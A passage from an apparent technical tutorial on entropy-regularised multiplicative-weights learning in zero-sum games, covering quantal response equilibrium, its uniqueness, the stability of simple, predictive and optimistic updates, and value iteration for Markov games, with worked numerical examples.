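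This makes a large difference when payoffs reverse. Suppose the first of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the second for 100 rounds, and then the second has a Q-value 1 higher. With η = 0.5, plain multiplicative weights has log-odds of 50 in favour of the first action at the reversal, so it needs another 100 rounds to return to an even mixture. With the same η and τ = 0.5, the regularised rule has log-odds of almost exactly 2 at the reversal and passes the even mixture on the third round after it.

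The same recursion keeps probabilities away from zero. Each new log-ratio is a weighted average of the old one, with weight 1 − ητ, and the current value of (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ, with weight ητ. If a learner starts from the uniform policy, its log-ratios therefore never exceed the largest possible gap in Q-values divided by τ. In the running example, the row player's first action earns 5q − 2 more than its second when the column player's first action has probability q, so the gap lies between −2 and 3. At τ = 1, the probability of the row player's first action stays between 0.119 and 0.953, whatever the column player does.

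The drawback is that the learner never converges to always playing its best action, even against a fixed opponent. In the table above, the limiting policy earns 0.787 per round, whereas always choosing the first action would earn 1.

### Quantal response equilibrium

When every player uses the regularised update, each player's fixed point depends on the others' policies. A set of policies is a fixed point for everyone at once if each player's policy is the softmax of its own Q-values against the others:

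π_i(a) ∝ exp(Q_i(a)/τ) for every player i, where Q_i depends on the other players' policies.

This is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Equivalently, no player can raise its expected payoff plus τ times its own entropy by changing its policy alone. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept to describe people who make mistakes, without using an entropy bonus. In their model, each player perceives each action's payoff with random noise and chooses the action that looks best. The noise is private, so the choice looks random to the other players. At equilibrium, each player's expectations about the others match the others' actual action probabilities.

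The softmax comes from one particular kind of noise. Suppose a player chooses the action with the largest Q(a) + τε(a), where the noise terms ε are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, under which ε is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If ε(a) = x, then action a beats action b when ε(b) is below x + (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ. Multiplying the probabilities of beating each other action, and integrating over x with the Gumbel density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

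Pr(a) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, with S = Σ_b exp((Q(b) − Q(a))/τ).

The quantity 1/S equals the softmax, exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ). The temperature τ is the scale of the noise. Economists often write λ = 1/τ and call λ the precision.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the noise is unrestricted, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any matrix game, and so predicts nothing. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with two actions that pay 1 and 2. The better action has no noise, and the worse one has noise of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The noise averages zero, but the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every action, the player is always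 more likely to pick the better action.

With that restriction, the model makes useful predictions about people. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss an experiment in which two players earn nothing unless exactly one gives way, in which case that player earns 2 and the other earns 6. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium each player gives way with probability 0.25, but the subjects did so 37% of the time. The softmax QRE with precision 0.4, or τ = 2.5, predicts about 40%. The same precision fits the 20–25% cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, although they warn that a precision fitted to one experiment need not suit another. In a learning algorithm, τ doesn't have to be estimated because the designer chooses it.

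### Existence and uniqueness

A QRE exists in every finite matrix game at every τ > 0, for any number of players. Given a set of policies, one per player, we can compute each player's Q-values against the others and replace each policy with the softmax of those Q-values. This map is continuous, and the sets of policies form a closed, bounded and convex region, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of policies maps to itself. That set is a QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey used this argument, which doesn't show how many equilibria there are or how to find one.

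In a two-player zero-sum game there is only one. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, and suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both QREs, with the row player's policy first. The row player's Q-values against y are Ay, so log x equals Ay/τ plus a constant, and likewise log x′ equals Ay′/τ plus a constant. The entries of x − x′ sum to zero, so the constants drop out of the product

⟨log x − log x′, x − x′⟩ = (1/τ)⟨A(y − y′), x − x′⟩.

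The column player receives the negative of the row player's payoff, and the same calculation gives

⟨log y − log y′, y − y′⟩ = −(1/τ)⟨A(y − y′), x − x′⟩.

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the left-hand sides must as well. But expanding the left-hand sides shows that their sum is

KL(x‖x′) + KL(x′‖x) + KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y).

None of these four terms is negative, so they are all zero and the two equilibria are the same. Sokota and colleagues prove uniqueness from a more general property, strong monotonicity, which they also use to prove convergence.

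The QRE is unique even if the game without entropy has many Nash equilibria. In a general-sum game, the two right-hand sides need not cancel, and there can be several QREs at low temperatures.

### The running example at τ = 1

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's first action earns 5q − 2 more than its second, and the column player's first action earns 2 − 5p more than its second. With two actions, a softmax depends only on this difference, so the QRE at τ = 1 solves

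p = 1/(1 + exp(2 − 5q)), q = 1/(1 + exp(5p − 2)).

In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so the two curves cross only once. Solving numerically gives p ≈ 0.489 and q ≈ 0.391. To check, the row player's actions earn 0.173 and 0.218 against q = 0.391, and the difference of −0.045 gives a softmax probability of p = 0.489. The column player's actions earn −0.466 and −0.023 against p = 0.489, and the difference of −0.443 gives q = 0.391.

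At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4. Adding entropy moves the row player's probability towards 0.5 but slightly lowers the column player's. The entropy bonus pushes both players towards an even mixture, but each player also responds to the other's shift. If the column player plays its first action more, the row player gains from doing the same, which adds to the row player's upward push. If the row player plays its first action more, the column player loses by playing its first action, which cancels the column player's upward push. A QRE is therefore not just the Nash equilibrium mixed with uniform noise. As τ falls to zero, the pair returns to (0.4, 0.4).

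### Markov games

In a Markov game, entropy in later states affects what an action is worth now. For a two-player zero-sum game, Cen and colleagues define a soft value function for the row player. Written with entropies, it is

V_τ(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + τH(π_1(·|s_t)) − τH(π_2(·|s_t)) ), starting from s_0 = s ],

where r is the row player's reward and a_t is the joint action. The soft Q-function is Q_τ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V_τ(s′). The column player's soft values are the negatives of these, so the game stays zero-sum. A QRE of the Markov game is a pair of policies that are, in every state, softmaxes of the players' own marginal soft Q-functions.

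The existence and uniqueness of this QRE follow from an iteration on tables of Q-values. In each state, a table defines a matrix game with entropy terms, which has exactly one QRE. The row player's payoff at that QRE, including the entropy terms, is the soft value of the state. Inserting the soft values into the definition of Q_τ gives a new table. If the entries of two tables differ by at most δ, the regularised payoff of every pair of policies also differs by at most δ, and so do the soft values. Discounting then reduces the difference between the new tables to at most γδ. Repeating the procedure therefore leads to the same table from any start, and Cen and colleagues show that the largest error after t repetitions is at most γ^t times the initial one. The procedure leaves the soft Q-function of any QRE unchanged, so there is only one such function, and it determines the policies in every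 state.

With more players or general rewards, one can give each player a bonus for its own entropy only. Soft values still vary continuously with the policies, so the Brouwer argument shows that a QRE exists, but it need not be unique. Leaving out the opponent's entropy doesn't change the equilibria of a matrix game, because a player can't affect its opponent's entropy. In a Markov game, a player can steer play towards states where its opponent acts more or less randomly, so the two conventions may lead to different equilibria even when the rewards are zero-sum.

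McKelvey and Palfrey's own extension to games with several stages, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), uses a different definition, the agent QRE, which treats each decision point as if a separate agent made the choice. As Sokota and colleagues explain, the policy at each point is a softmax of ordinary Q-values, which leave out the entropy from later decisions. For example, if a player chooses among three outcomes worth 0 each, all at once, a softmax gives each a probability of 1/3. If the player instead first takes outcome A or moves on, and then chooses between B and C, both first-stage options are worth 0 under the agent QRE, so A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With soft values at τ = 1 and no discounting, moving on is worth log 2, the entropy of the later choice. The player then moves on with probability 2/3, and each outcome again has a probability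 of 1/3.

The agent QRE's sensitivity to how a choice is split up helps it describe people, since the 1998 article matches it to experiments where people's behaviour changed in such cases. For learning in zero-sum Markov games, soft values have the advantage that the entropy terms are part of the objective. The equilibrium then solves a single max-min problem, which the uniqueness proof above relies on.

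### A reference policy in place of entropy

Entropy draws every policy towards the uniform one, but a designer may want to draw it towards another policy π_ref instead. To do this, replace τH(π) with −τ KL(π‖π_ref). The gradient's entry for action a becomes Q(a) − τ log(π_t(a)/π_ref(a)), up to a constant, and the linearised update becomes

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ητ) π_ref(a)^(ητ) exp(ηQ(a)).

Setting π_{t+1} = π_t gives the fixed point

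π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ).

With a uniform π_ref over n actions, KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − H(π), so the fixed point is the ordinary softmax. For Q = (1, 0, 0), τ = 0.5 and π_ref = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the fixed point is about (0.451, 0.366, 0.183). The first action has the highest value, but its low reference probability keeps its fixed-point probability below one half. An action with zero probability under π_ref has zero probability at every temperature.

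Sokota and colleagues call π_ref a magnet, and their exact update changes in the same way. The zero-sum uniqueness proof also works when each player has a fixed reference policy that gives every action positive probability, because the log π_ref term added to the logarithm of a player's equilibrium policy cancels when one subtracts the logarithms for two equilibria.

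## Making two learners settle in a single-state game

In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, the QRE is unique, and a regularised learner converges to a softmax against a fixed opponent. These facts do not imply that two learners will reach the QRE together, because each player's Q-values change whenever the other player updates. This section covers single-state games, where no later states affect the payoffs, and assumes that both players receive exact Q-values in every round.

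### The running example in log-odds

As before, p and q are the row and column players' probabilities of choosing their first actions, which earn 5q − 2 and 2 − 5p more than their second actions. Let u = log(p/(1−p)) and v = log(q/(1−q)) be the corresponding log-odds. The regularised update therefore becomes

u′ = (1−ητ)u + η(5q − 2),

v′ = (1−ητ)v + η(2 − 5p).

Near the QRE, a small change du in the row player's log-odds changes p by p(1−p)du, and likewise for q. Small errors therefore evolve as

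du′ = (1−ητ)du + 5ηq(1−q)dv,

dv′ = (1−ητ)dv − 5ηp(1−p)du.

The eigenvalues of this linear map are (1−ητ) ± 5ηi√κ, where κ = p(1−p)q(1−q). They are complex, so the errors rotate: an error in one player's policy turns into an error in the other's. The modulus of the eigenvalues,

√((1−ητ)² + 25η²κ),

is the factor by which the error grows or shrinks per round, averaged over a rotation.

For plain multiplicative weights, τ = 0 and the fixed point is the Nash equilibrium (0.4, 0.4), so κ = 0.24² = 0.0576. The modulus is then √(1 + 1.44η²), which exceeds 1 at every step size, so the learners spiral outward, though more slowly with a smaller step. At η = 0.1, the error grows by 46% over a cycle of about 53 rounds. At η = 0.01, it grows by 4% over a cycle of about 524 rounds.

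With entropy, the modulus is below 1 as long as

η < 2τ/(τ² + 25κ).

The error shrinks fastest at half that limit.

| Temperature τ | QRE (p, q) | Stable for η below | Best η | Rounds to cut the error tenfold at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.489, 0.391) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 0.1 | (0.409, 0.393) | 0.14 | 0.069 | 666 |
| 0.01 | (0.401, 0.399) | 0.014 | 0.0069 | about 66,300 |

In each round, entropy pulls the players inwards by a fraction of about ητ, while the rotation pushes them outwards by about 25κη²/2. The inward pull is stronger only if η is at most of order τ. The net pull per round is then of order τ², so the time to converge grows like 1/τ².

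Above the limit, the players never settle. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, for example, small errors grow by 0.9% per round. The entropy term still caps the log-odds, which keeps play away from the boundary, and the players keep circling the QRE.

These limits apply to the linearised update and to policies already close to the QRE. The exact form, magnetic mirror descent, is stable for step sizes up to about 4.1 at τ = 1 but only up to 0.14 at τ = 0.1. Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent converges from any starting point, also with a step size of order τ.

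### Why plain multiplicative weights moves outwards

The outward spiral is not a peculiarity of the example, and one identity explains it for every zero-sum matrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Cen and colleagues use this identity throughout their 2021 paper on matrix games. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, and write z = (x, y) for both players' policies together. KL(z‖w) is the sum of the two players' KL divergences. Suppose the players move from z to z′, with each computing its Q-values against some policy pair ẑ = (x̂, ŷ), which need not be the current one. For the row player, the update and the QRE condition are

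log x′ = (1−ητ) log x + ηAŷ + constant,

ητ log x* = ηAy* + constant.

Subtract the second line from the first and take the product with x̂ − x*. As in the proof that the QRE is unique, the constants drop out, which leaves η⟨A(ŷ − y*), x̂ − x*⟩ for the row player and its negative for the column player. Adding the two gives

⟨log z′ − (1−ητ) log z − ητ log z*, ẑ − z*⟩ = 0.

This also holds at τ = 0 for a Nash equilibrium z* in which both players use all their actions, because all the entries of Ay* are then equal.

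In the ordinary simultaneous update, each player responds to the other's current policy, so ẑ = z. Writing the products as KL divergences gives

KL(z*‖z′) = (1−ητ)KL(z*‖z) − ητKL(z‖z*) + KL(z‖z′).

Without entropy this reduces to KL(z*‖z′) = KL(z*‖z) + KL(z‖z′). Each round, the divergence from equilibrium grows by exactly KL(z‖z′), the divergence between the players' old and new strategies. In the running example, with η = 0.5 and uniform starting strategies, it rises from 0.040 to 0.056 in the first round.

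Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this drift takes play to the boundary, where some action's probability is zero. Their result also holds when the players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for constant step sizes up to 1/4. The argument is by contradiction. If the divergence stayed below some bound, the policies would stay in a closed region that touches neither the boundary nor the equilibrium. Every update there moves the policies by at least some fixed amount, so the divergence would grow by at least a fixed amount each round and eventually exceed the bound.

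Play does not settle at the boundary either. Cheung shows that if the only equilibrium is fully mixed and the step size is small enough, at least two action probabilities repeatedly fall below any threshold, however low, and then rise back above a fixed level. In the running example, each player would spend long stretches almost always choosing one action before switching to the other.

In continuous time, by contrast, the players orbit the equilibrium, and their divergence from it stays constant. The extra term KL(z‖z′) is of order η² per round, and a unit of time contains 1/η rounds, so its total effect vanishes as η goes to zero. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that from almost every start, play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Their proof covers a family of follow-the-regularised-leader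 methods, even when the two players use different ones. If no equilibrium uses every action, play first drops the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycles among the rest. It converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic.

Along these orbits, each player's average regret falls like 1/t, faster than the 1/√T that multiplicative weights guarantees in discrete rounds.

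### Responding to the next policy instead of the current one

The outward push comes from the term KL(z‖z′), which has a plus sign because each player responds to a policy that its opponent is about to abandon. Suppose instead that each player could respond to the opponent's next policy. Cen and colleagues call this the implicit update:

x′ ∝ x^(1−ητ) exp(ηAy′), y′ ∝ y^(1−ητ) exp(−ηAᵀx′).

Now ẑ = z′, and the identity becomes

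KL(z*‖z′) + ητKL(z′‖z*) + (1−ητ)KL(z′‖z) = (1−ητ)KL(z*‖z).

For ητ ≤ 1, none of the terms on the left is negative, so

KL(z*‖z′) ≤ (1−ητ)KL(z*‖z).

Each round multiplies the divergence by at most 1−ητ, whatever the payoffs and the number of actions. Close to the QRE, KL(z′‖z*) and KL(z*‖z′) are nearly equal, so the factor falls to about (1−ητ)/(1+ητ).

With η = 1/τ, the bound implies that the players reach the QRE in one step. But each player's new policy depends on the other's, so they would have to solve a pair of equations to take a step, and at η = 1/τ those equations are the QRE conditions themselves. With smaller steps, the players still can't compute their updates directly, because neither knows the other's next policy.

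### The predictive and optimistic updates

A prediction can stand in for the unknown next policy. Cen and colleagues give two algorithms that do this. In the predictive update, each round has four steps:

1. Each player receives its payoffs against the other's current policy: Ay_t for the row player and −Aᵀx_t for the column player.
2. Each computes a predicted policy by one ordinary regularised update: x̄_{t+1} ∝ x_t^(1−ητ) exp(ηAy_t) and ȳ_{t+1} ∝ y_t^(1−ητ) exp(−ηAᵀx_t).
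3. Both play their predicted policies and receive the payoffs Aȳ_{t+1} and −Aᵀx̄_{t+1}.
4. Each goes back to its old policy and updates it with these payoffs: x_{t+1} ∝ x_t^(1−ητ) exp(ηAȳ_{t+1}) and y_{t+1} ∝ y_t^(1−ητ) exp(−ηAᵀx̄_{t+1}).

The optimistic update (OMWU) saves one set of payoffs per round by reusing old ones. It starts with ȳ_0 = y_0 and x̄_0 = x_0, and each round has three steps:

1. Each player predicts with the payoffs it stored in the previous round: x̄_{t+1} ∝ x_t^(1−ητ) exp(ηAȳ_t), and similarly for the column player.
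2. Both play their predicted policies, receive the payoffs Aȳ_{t+1} and −Aᵀx̄_{t+1}, and store them.
3. Each updates its old policy with the new payoffs, exactly as in step 4 of the predictive update.

Both algorithms suit independent learners because each player needs only its own payoff vector, but the players must update in step with each other.

In the running example with τ = 1, η = 0.2 and an even start, one ordinary update moves the players to (0.525, 0.475). The row player moves away from its QRE value of 0.489 because it responds to an opponent that is still playing evenly. The predictive update treats (0.525, 0.475) as a forecast, recomputes the payoffs there, and uses them to move the players from the even start to (0.519, 0.469). The row player is then closer to its QRE value than after the ordinary update, and so is the column player, whose QRE value is 0.391.

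The convergence proof follows the one for the implicit update, with a correction for the error in the prediction. Set ẑ = z̄, the predicted pair. The identity becomes

KL(z*‖z′) = (1−ητ)KL(z*‖z) − (1−ητ)KL(z̄‖z) − ητKL(z̄‖z*) − KL(z′‖z̄) + E,

where E = ⟨log z̄ − log z′, z̄ − z′⟩ is the price of a wrong prediction. For the predictive update, x̄ and x′ differ only because the row player computed one against y and the other against ȳ. The row player's share of E is therefore η⟨A(y − ȳ), x̄ − x′⟩, a product of two small movements. Let M be the largest absolute payoff. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the squared ℓ1 distance between two distributions by twice their KL divergence, then gives

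E ≤ ηM[KL(z′‖z̄) + KL(z̄‖z)].

The identity subtracts both of these divergences. If η(τ + M) ≤ 1, the subtracted amounts are at least as large as E, so KL(z*‖z′) ≤ (1−ητ)KL(z*‖z). The proof for OMWU has one more term because its predictions use the previous round's payoffs.

The players predict only the payoffs, not the entropy term. An older method, mirror prox, would also compute the entropy bonus at the predicted policy, so its update multiplies the old policy by x̄_{t+1}^(−ητ) instead of raising it to the power 1−ητ. In the 2024 journal version, Cen and colleagues say that leaving the entropy out of the prediction gives a simpler update and a tractable proof. They leave open whether mirror prox has a similar guarantee.

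### The convergence theorem

The theorem requires

- η ≤ 1/(τ + 2M) for the predictive update;
- η ≤ 1/(2τ + 2M) and η ≤ 1/(4M) for OMWU.

Under these limits, Cen and colleagues prove that after t rounds of either algorithm

KL(z*‖z_t) ≤ (1−ητ)^t KL(z*‖z_0).

The predicted policies, which the players actually play, satisfy the same bound up to a factor of 2. The theorem also covers the regularised duality gap, which counts each player's entropy as part of its payoff. For the predicted policies it is at most

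(1/η + 2M²/τ)(1−ητ)^(t−1) KL(z*‖z_0).

A third bound limits the largest error in any action's log-probability. This is useful because the KL divergence can be small even when the probability of a rare action has a large relative error.

These last-iterate guarantees hold at every round. The players may use different temperatures, in which case the larger one limits the step size and the smaller one sets the rate of convergence.

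The number of actions hardly matters for the number of rounds. From a uniform start, KL(z*‖z_0) is at most log m + log n for m and n actions, so reaching a divergence of ε takes at most about

(1/(ητ)) log((log m + log n)/ε)

rounds. With ητ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is about 6,800 rounds for 100 actions each and 7,900 for a million actions each. A round does cost more in the larger game, since computing the payoffs exactly means multiplying a policy by the whole payoff matrix.

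Cen and colleagues also ran both algorithms on random games with 100 actions per player and payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They fixed η = 0.1, well inside the limits. At τ = 0.01 the errors fell at a steady exponential rate, and the two algorithms' curves overlapped. In a second test, errors after 1,000 rounds were smaller at higher temperatures. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound on the KL divergence falls over 1,000 rounds by 63% at τ = 0.01 and by a factor of about 23,000 at τ = 0.1. Random payoff matrices with exact feedback are a mild test, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but do not probe its worst cases.

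### Why optimism allows a constant step size

The theorem's upper limit on the step size depends on the payoffs and does not shrink with τ. Shifting the running example's payoffs by 0.5, as before, gives M = 1.5, so OMWU may use η = 1/6 whether τ is 1, 0.1 or 0.01. Since the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1−ητ per round, the time to converge grows like 1/τ, compared with 1/τ² for the simple rule.

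Cutting the error tenfold corresponds to cutting the KL divergence a hundredfold. With η = 1/6, the theorem guarantees this reduction within 274 rounds at τ = 0.1 and within about 2,760 at τ = 0.01. The simple rule, at its best step size, needs 666 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 66,300 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 1, the simple rule needs 9 rounds, fewer than the theorem's bound of 26. Optimism is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly at low temperatures.

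The predictive update improves on the simple one because it reverses the sign of the second-order term that pushed the simple update outwards, so entropy no longer has to overcome that push. Let m = 5√κ be the strength of the rotation. Without entropy, the simple update has eigenvalues 1 ± iηm, with squared modulus 1 + η²m². The predictive update computes the payoffs again at the predicted point, which applies the rotation twice and adds a term of −η²m². Its eigenvalues are 1 − η²m² ± iηm, with squared modulus 1 − η²m² + η⁴m⁴, which is below 1 whenever ηm < 1.

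The next table gives the factor by which the error grows or shrinks each round near equilibrium in the running example, at η = 0.2. A value above 1 means that the players move away from equilibrium.

| Update | τ = 0 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.028 | 1.009 | 0.836 |
| Implicit | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.777 |
| Predictive | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.766 |
| Optimistic | 0.969 | 0.948 | 0.760 |

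OMWU still converges here with a step size of 0.2, slightly above the theorem's limit of 1/6, so the theorem's step-size limits are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The two practical algorithms also do as well here as the implicit update, which no player could carry out.

### Regret against an arbitrary opponent

The convergence theorem assumes that both players run the same algorithm. Cen and colleagues also bound the regret of a single player that uses regularised OMWU against an opponent that may do anything. The player starts from the uniform policy and lowers its step size over time, with η_t = 1/((t+1)τ) in round t, counting from zero. Its regret counts its entropy as part of its payoff. With n actions, this regularised regret after T rounds is at most

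(1/τ)(log T + 1)(τ log n + 5M)² + 4M.

This bound grows only logarithmically in T, whereas the bound for plain multiplicative weights grows like √T. Its constants are large, though. In the running example at τ = 1, it is about 690 after 10,000 rounds, against 250 for plain multiplicative weights, and it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 120,000 rounds. The two bounds also cover different kinds of regret, because that of plain multiplicative weights has no entropy term. Bounding regret in the original payoffs adds a term of at most 2τT log n. Letting τ shrink like √(log T/T) then gives a total of order √(T log T), slightly worse than plain multiplicative weights.

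The regret bound and the convergence theorem need different step sizes, so they don't apply to the same run. With the decreasing schedule, 1−η_tτ equals t/(t+1), and repeated updates make the policy a softmax, at temperature τ, of the unweighted average of all past Q-values. The first round then counts as much as the latest one, whereas a constant step size gives older rounds less weight.

### Optimism without entropy can be arbitrarily slow

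In the running example, the optimistic update converges even at τ = 0, which raises the question of whether entropy is needed. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) showed in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that unregularised OMWU converges to the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game if that equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough. They gave no rate, but Wei and co-authors later proved an exponential one with a constant that depends on the game.

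Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) show in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that this dependence is unavoidable. Their counterexample has only two actions per player. The entries below are the row player's losses and the column player's gains, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
|---|---|---|
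| Row player: first action | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row player: second action | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses its first action with probability 1/(1+δ), close to 1, and the column player chooses its first action with probability just under ½. The column player's first action can be worse than its second by as much as 1 but better by at most δ, so if the column player comes to favour its second action, it takes a very long time to switch back.

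Starting from even policies, OMWU goes through three stages:

1. The column player's first action does badly, so its probability falls well below ½. In response, the row player raises the probability of its own first action to the equilibrium level.
2. The column player's first action is now slightly better than its second, but by at most δ per round, so its probability takes on the order of 1/(ηδ) rounds to climb back. All this time the row player's first action is also the better one, and it builds up an enormous lead in total payoff.
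3. The column player reaches its equilibrium probability, and the row player should now start using its second action more. But its policy depends on the sum of all past payoffs, and the lead from the second stage takes another 1/(ηδ) rounds or so to wear off. Meanwhile the column player moves well past equilibrium.

At the end of the third stage, the duality gap is at least a positive constant independent of δ. Halving δ roughly doubles the time to reach that point. So no bound on the gap that depends only on the number of actions and the number of rounds can go to zero, as the number of rounds grows, for every game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

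With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the column player's log-odds can rise by only about 0.001 per round in the second stage, so they would take about 2,500 rounds to return from −2.5 to zero. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, the row player's probability came within e^(−50) of 1, and the calculation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

Convergence is slow near the equilibrium too. The strength of the rotation, m, satisfies m² ≈ δ/4 in this game, and without entropy the optimistic update shrinks the error by a fraction of only about η²m²/2 per round. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, reducing the error tenfold takes about 184,000 rounds.

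Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to the algorithm not forgetting past payoffs. The same lower bound holds for optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with several other regularisers, including the squared Euclidean norm, because all of these methods act on total past payoffs. The bound does not hold for optimistic gradient descent, which has a last-iterate bound of order 1/√T that depends only on the size of the game. When optimistic gradient descent pushes an action's probability to 1, the projection onto the simplex discards any surplus, so the probability starts to fall soon after the payoffs reverse.

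The lower bound is for constant step sizes. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing step sizes don't help, because they make the players even slower to correct a mistake, and their simulations with one adaptive schedule show the same cycling. The bound also applies to the latest policies, not the best so far. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* later proved that in games with two actions per player, the smallest duality gap that OMWU has reached by round T shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/6), but a player that sees only its own payoffs can't tell which round that was.

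Entropy regularisation makes multiplicative weights gradually discount old payoffs. In the game above, the row player's first action is never better than its second by more than ½, so the regularised rule keeps the log-odds of the first action over the second below 1/(2τ), which is 10 at τ = 0.05. OMWU can use η = 0.25 here, so its memory covers roughly the last 80 rounds and the KL divergence from the QRE shrinks by at least 1.25% per round, however small δ is.

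With entropy regularisation, the players converge to the QRE instead of the Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, they choose their first actions with probabilities of about 0.957 and 0.341 at the QRE, compared with 0.990 and 0.495 at the Nash equilibrium. The QRE has a duality gap of about 0.018 in the original game.

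## Updating values while the policies change

The convergence theorem for single-state games assumes that the payoff matrix stays the same from round to round. Each state of a Markov game is also a matrix game, but its payoffs are joint Q-values, which include the value of the next state. When the players change their policies in later states, the payoffs in earlier states change too.

Suppose the running example is a state X in a game with γ = 0.5. If both players choose their second actions in X, the game moves to a state Y, and otherwise it ends. In Y they play the running example with every payoff multiplied by 10, and then the game ends. At equilibrium Y is worth 2, so both players should choose their first action in X with probability 0.5, as in the earlier example with a later state.

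But Y is worth 2 only if the players have already learned to play its equilibrium. If they are still circling it, with each player's probability swinging between 0.2 and 0.6, a quarter of a cycle apart, then the payoff in Y swings between 1 and 3, and the equilibrium probability in X moves between 0.455 and 0.538. Even if X were solved exactly at every step, its solution would keep changing.

Low temperatures can make this worse. Cen and colleagues (2021) show that if the payoffs of a regularised matrix game change by at most δ, the log-probabilities at its QRE change by at most (2/τ)(2M/τ + 1)δ, where M is the largest absolute payoff. With M = 10 and τ = 0.1, this worst-case bound is about 4,000δ. In many Markov games, the states also lead back to one another, so an error in one state's policy can spread through the values and return to that state's payoffs.

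A learner can hold the payoffs fixed while it solves each state's game, or it can update the policies and the values together, with the values changing more slowly.

### Solving every state before updating the values

The 2021 paper freezes the payoffs. Its method has an inner loop that updates policies and an outer loop that updates values. Starting from a Q-table of zeros, each pass of the outer loop has three steps:

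1. In every state, both players start from uniform policies and run the predictive or optimistic update for a fixed number of rounds, using the current Q-table as the payoff matrix.
2. The soft value V(s) becomes the regularised payoff of the last pair of policies in state s.
3. Inserting these soft values into the definition of the soft Q-function gives the new Q-table.

If the inner loop found every QRE exactly, this would be the iteration that proved the QRE unique, and each pass would multiply the largest error in the Q-table by at most γ. A finite inner loop leaves some error in each soft value. Suppose that error is at most (1−γ)ε, and let E_k be the largest error in the Q-table after k passes. Then

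E_{k+1} ≤ γE_k + (1−γ)ε, and so E_k ≤ γ^k E_0 + ε.

The inner errors don't pile up, because discounting shrinks the old ones as fast as new ones arrive.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and ten actions per player, the theorem's step size is about 0.04. In a matrix game, the regularised payoff of the predicted policies differs from its equilibrium value by at most (3/η)(1−ητ)^t KL(z*‖z_0) after t rounds. About 3,200 rounds of the predictive update bring this bound below 0.001, which corresponds to ε = 0.01. The outer loop needs 68 passes to reduce the initial error from at most about 12 to 0.01. So about 215,000 policy updates per state guarantee a Q-error of at most 0.02.

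In general, the total number of updates is of order 1/((1−γ)²τ), times the square of a logarithm in 1/ε. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because the method solves the matrix games at all states in parallel and the discounting argument uses only the largest error. The step sizes are also practical. Cen and colleagues ran the method with η = 0.005, about the largest value their theorem allows, on a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99. The Q-error fell faster at higher temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

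The drawback is that the players must agree on when each inner loop ends and keep the Q-table fixed until then. Each inner loop also restarts from uniform policies, which discards the policies learned in the previous pass. Stopping early in a pass therefore gives nearly uniform policies, even if the Q-table is already accurate. Practical multi-agent methods mostly update policies and values at the same time, and theorists would like guarantees for that.

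### Updating policies and values together

In 2022, Cen and colleagues, this time with Simon Du and Lin Xiao as co-authors, published a single-loop method. It applies the regularised optimistic update in every state and maintains a running estimate V_t(s) of each state's soft value. As in the single-state game, x and y are the two players' policies, and bars mark the predicted policies that they actually play. The initial policies are uniform, the Q-table is zero, and V_0 is τ times the difference between the logarithms of the two players' numbers of actions. In round t, every state carries out these steps:

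1. Each player updates its old policy to x_t or y_t as in OMWU, with Q_t as the payoff matrix. (Round 0 skips this step.)
2. Each player reuses the same payoffs to predict its next policy, x̄_{t+1} or ȳ_{t+1}.
3. The Q-table takes in the current value estimates: Q_{t+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V_t(s′), where a is the joint action.
4. The value estimate moves a small part of the way towards the regularised payoff of the predicted policies:

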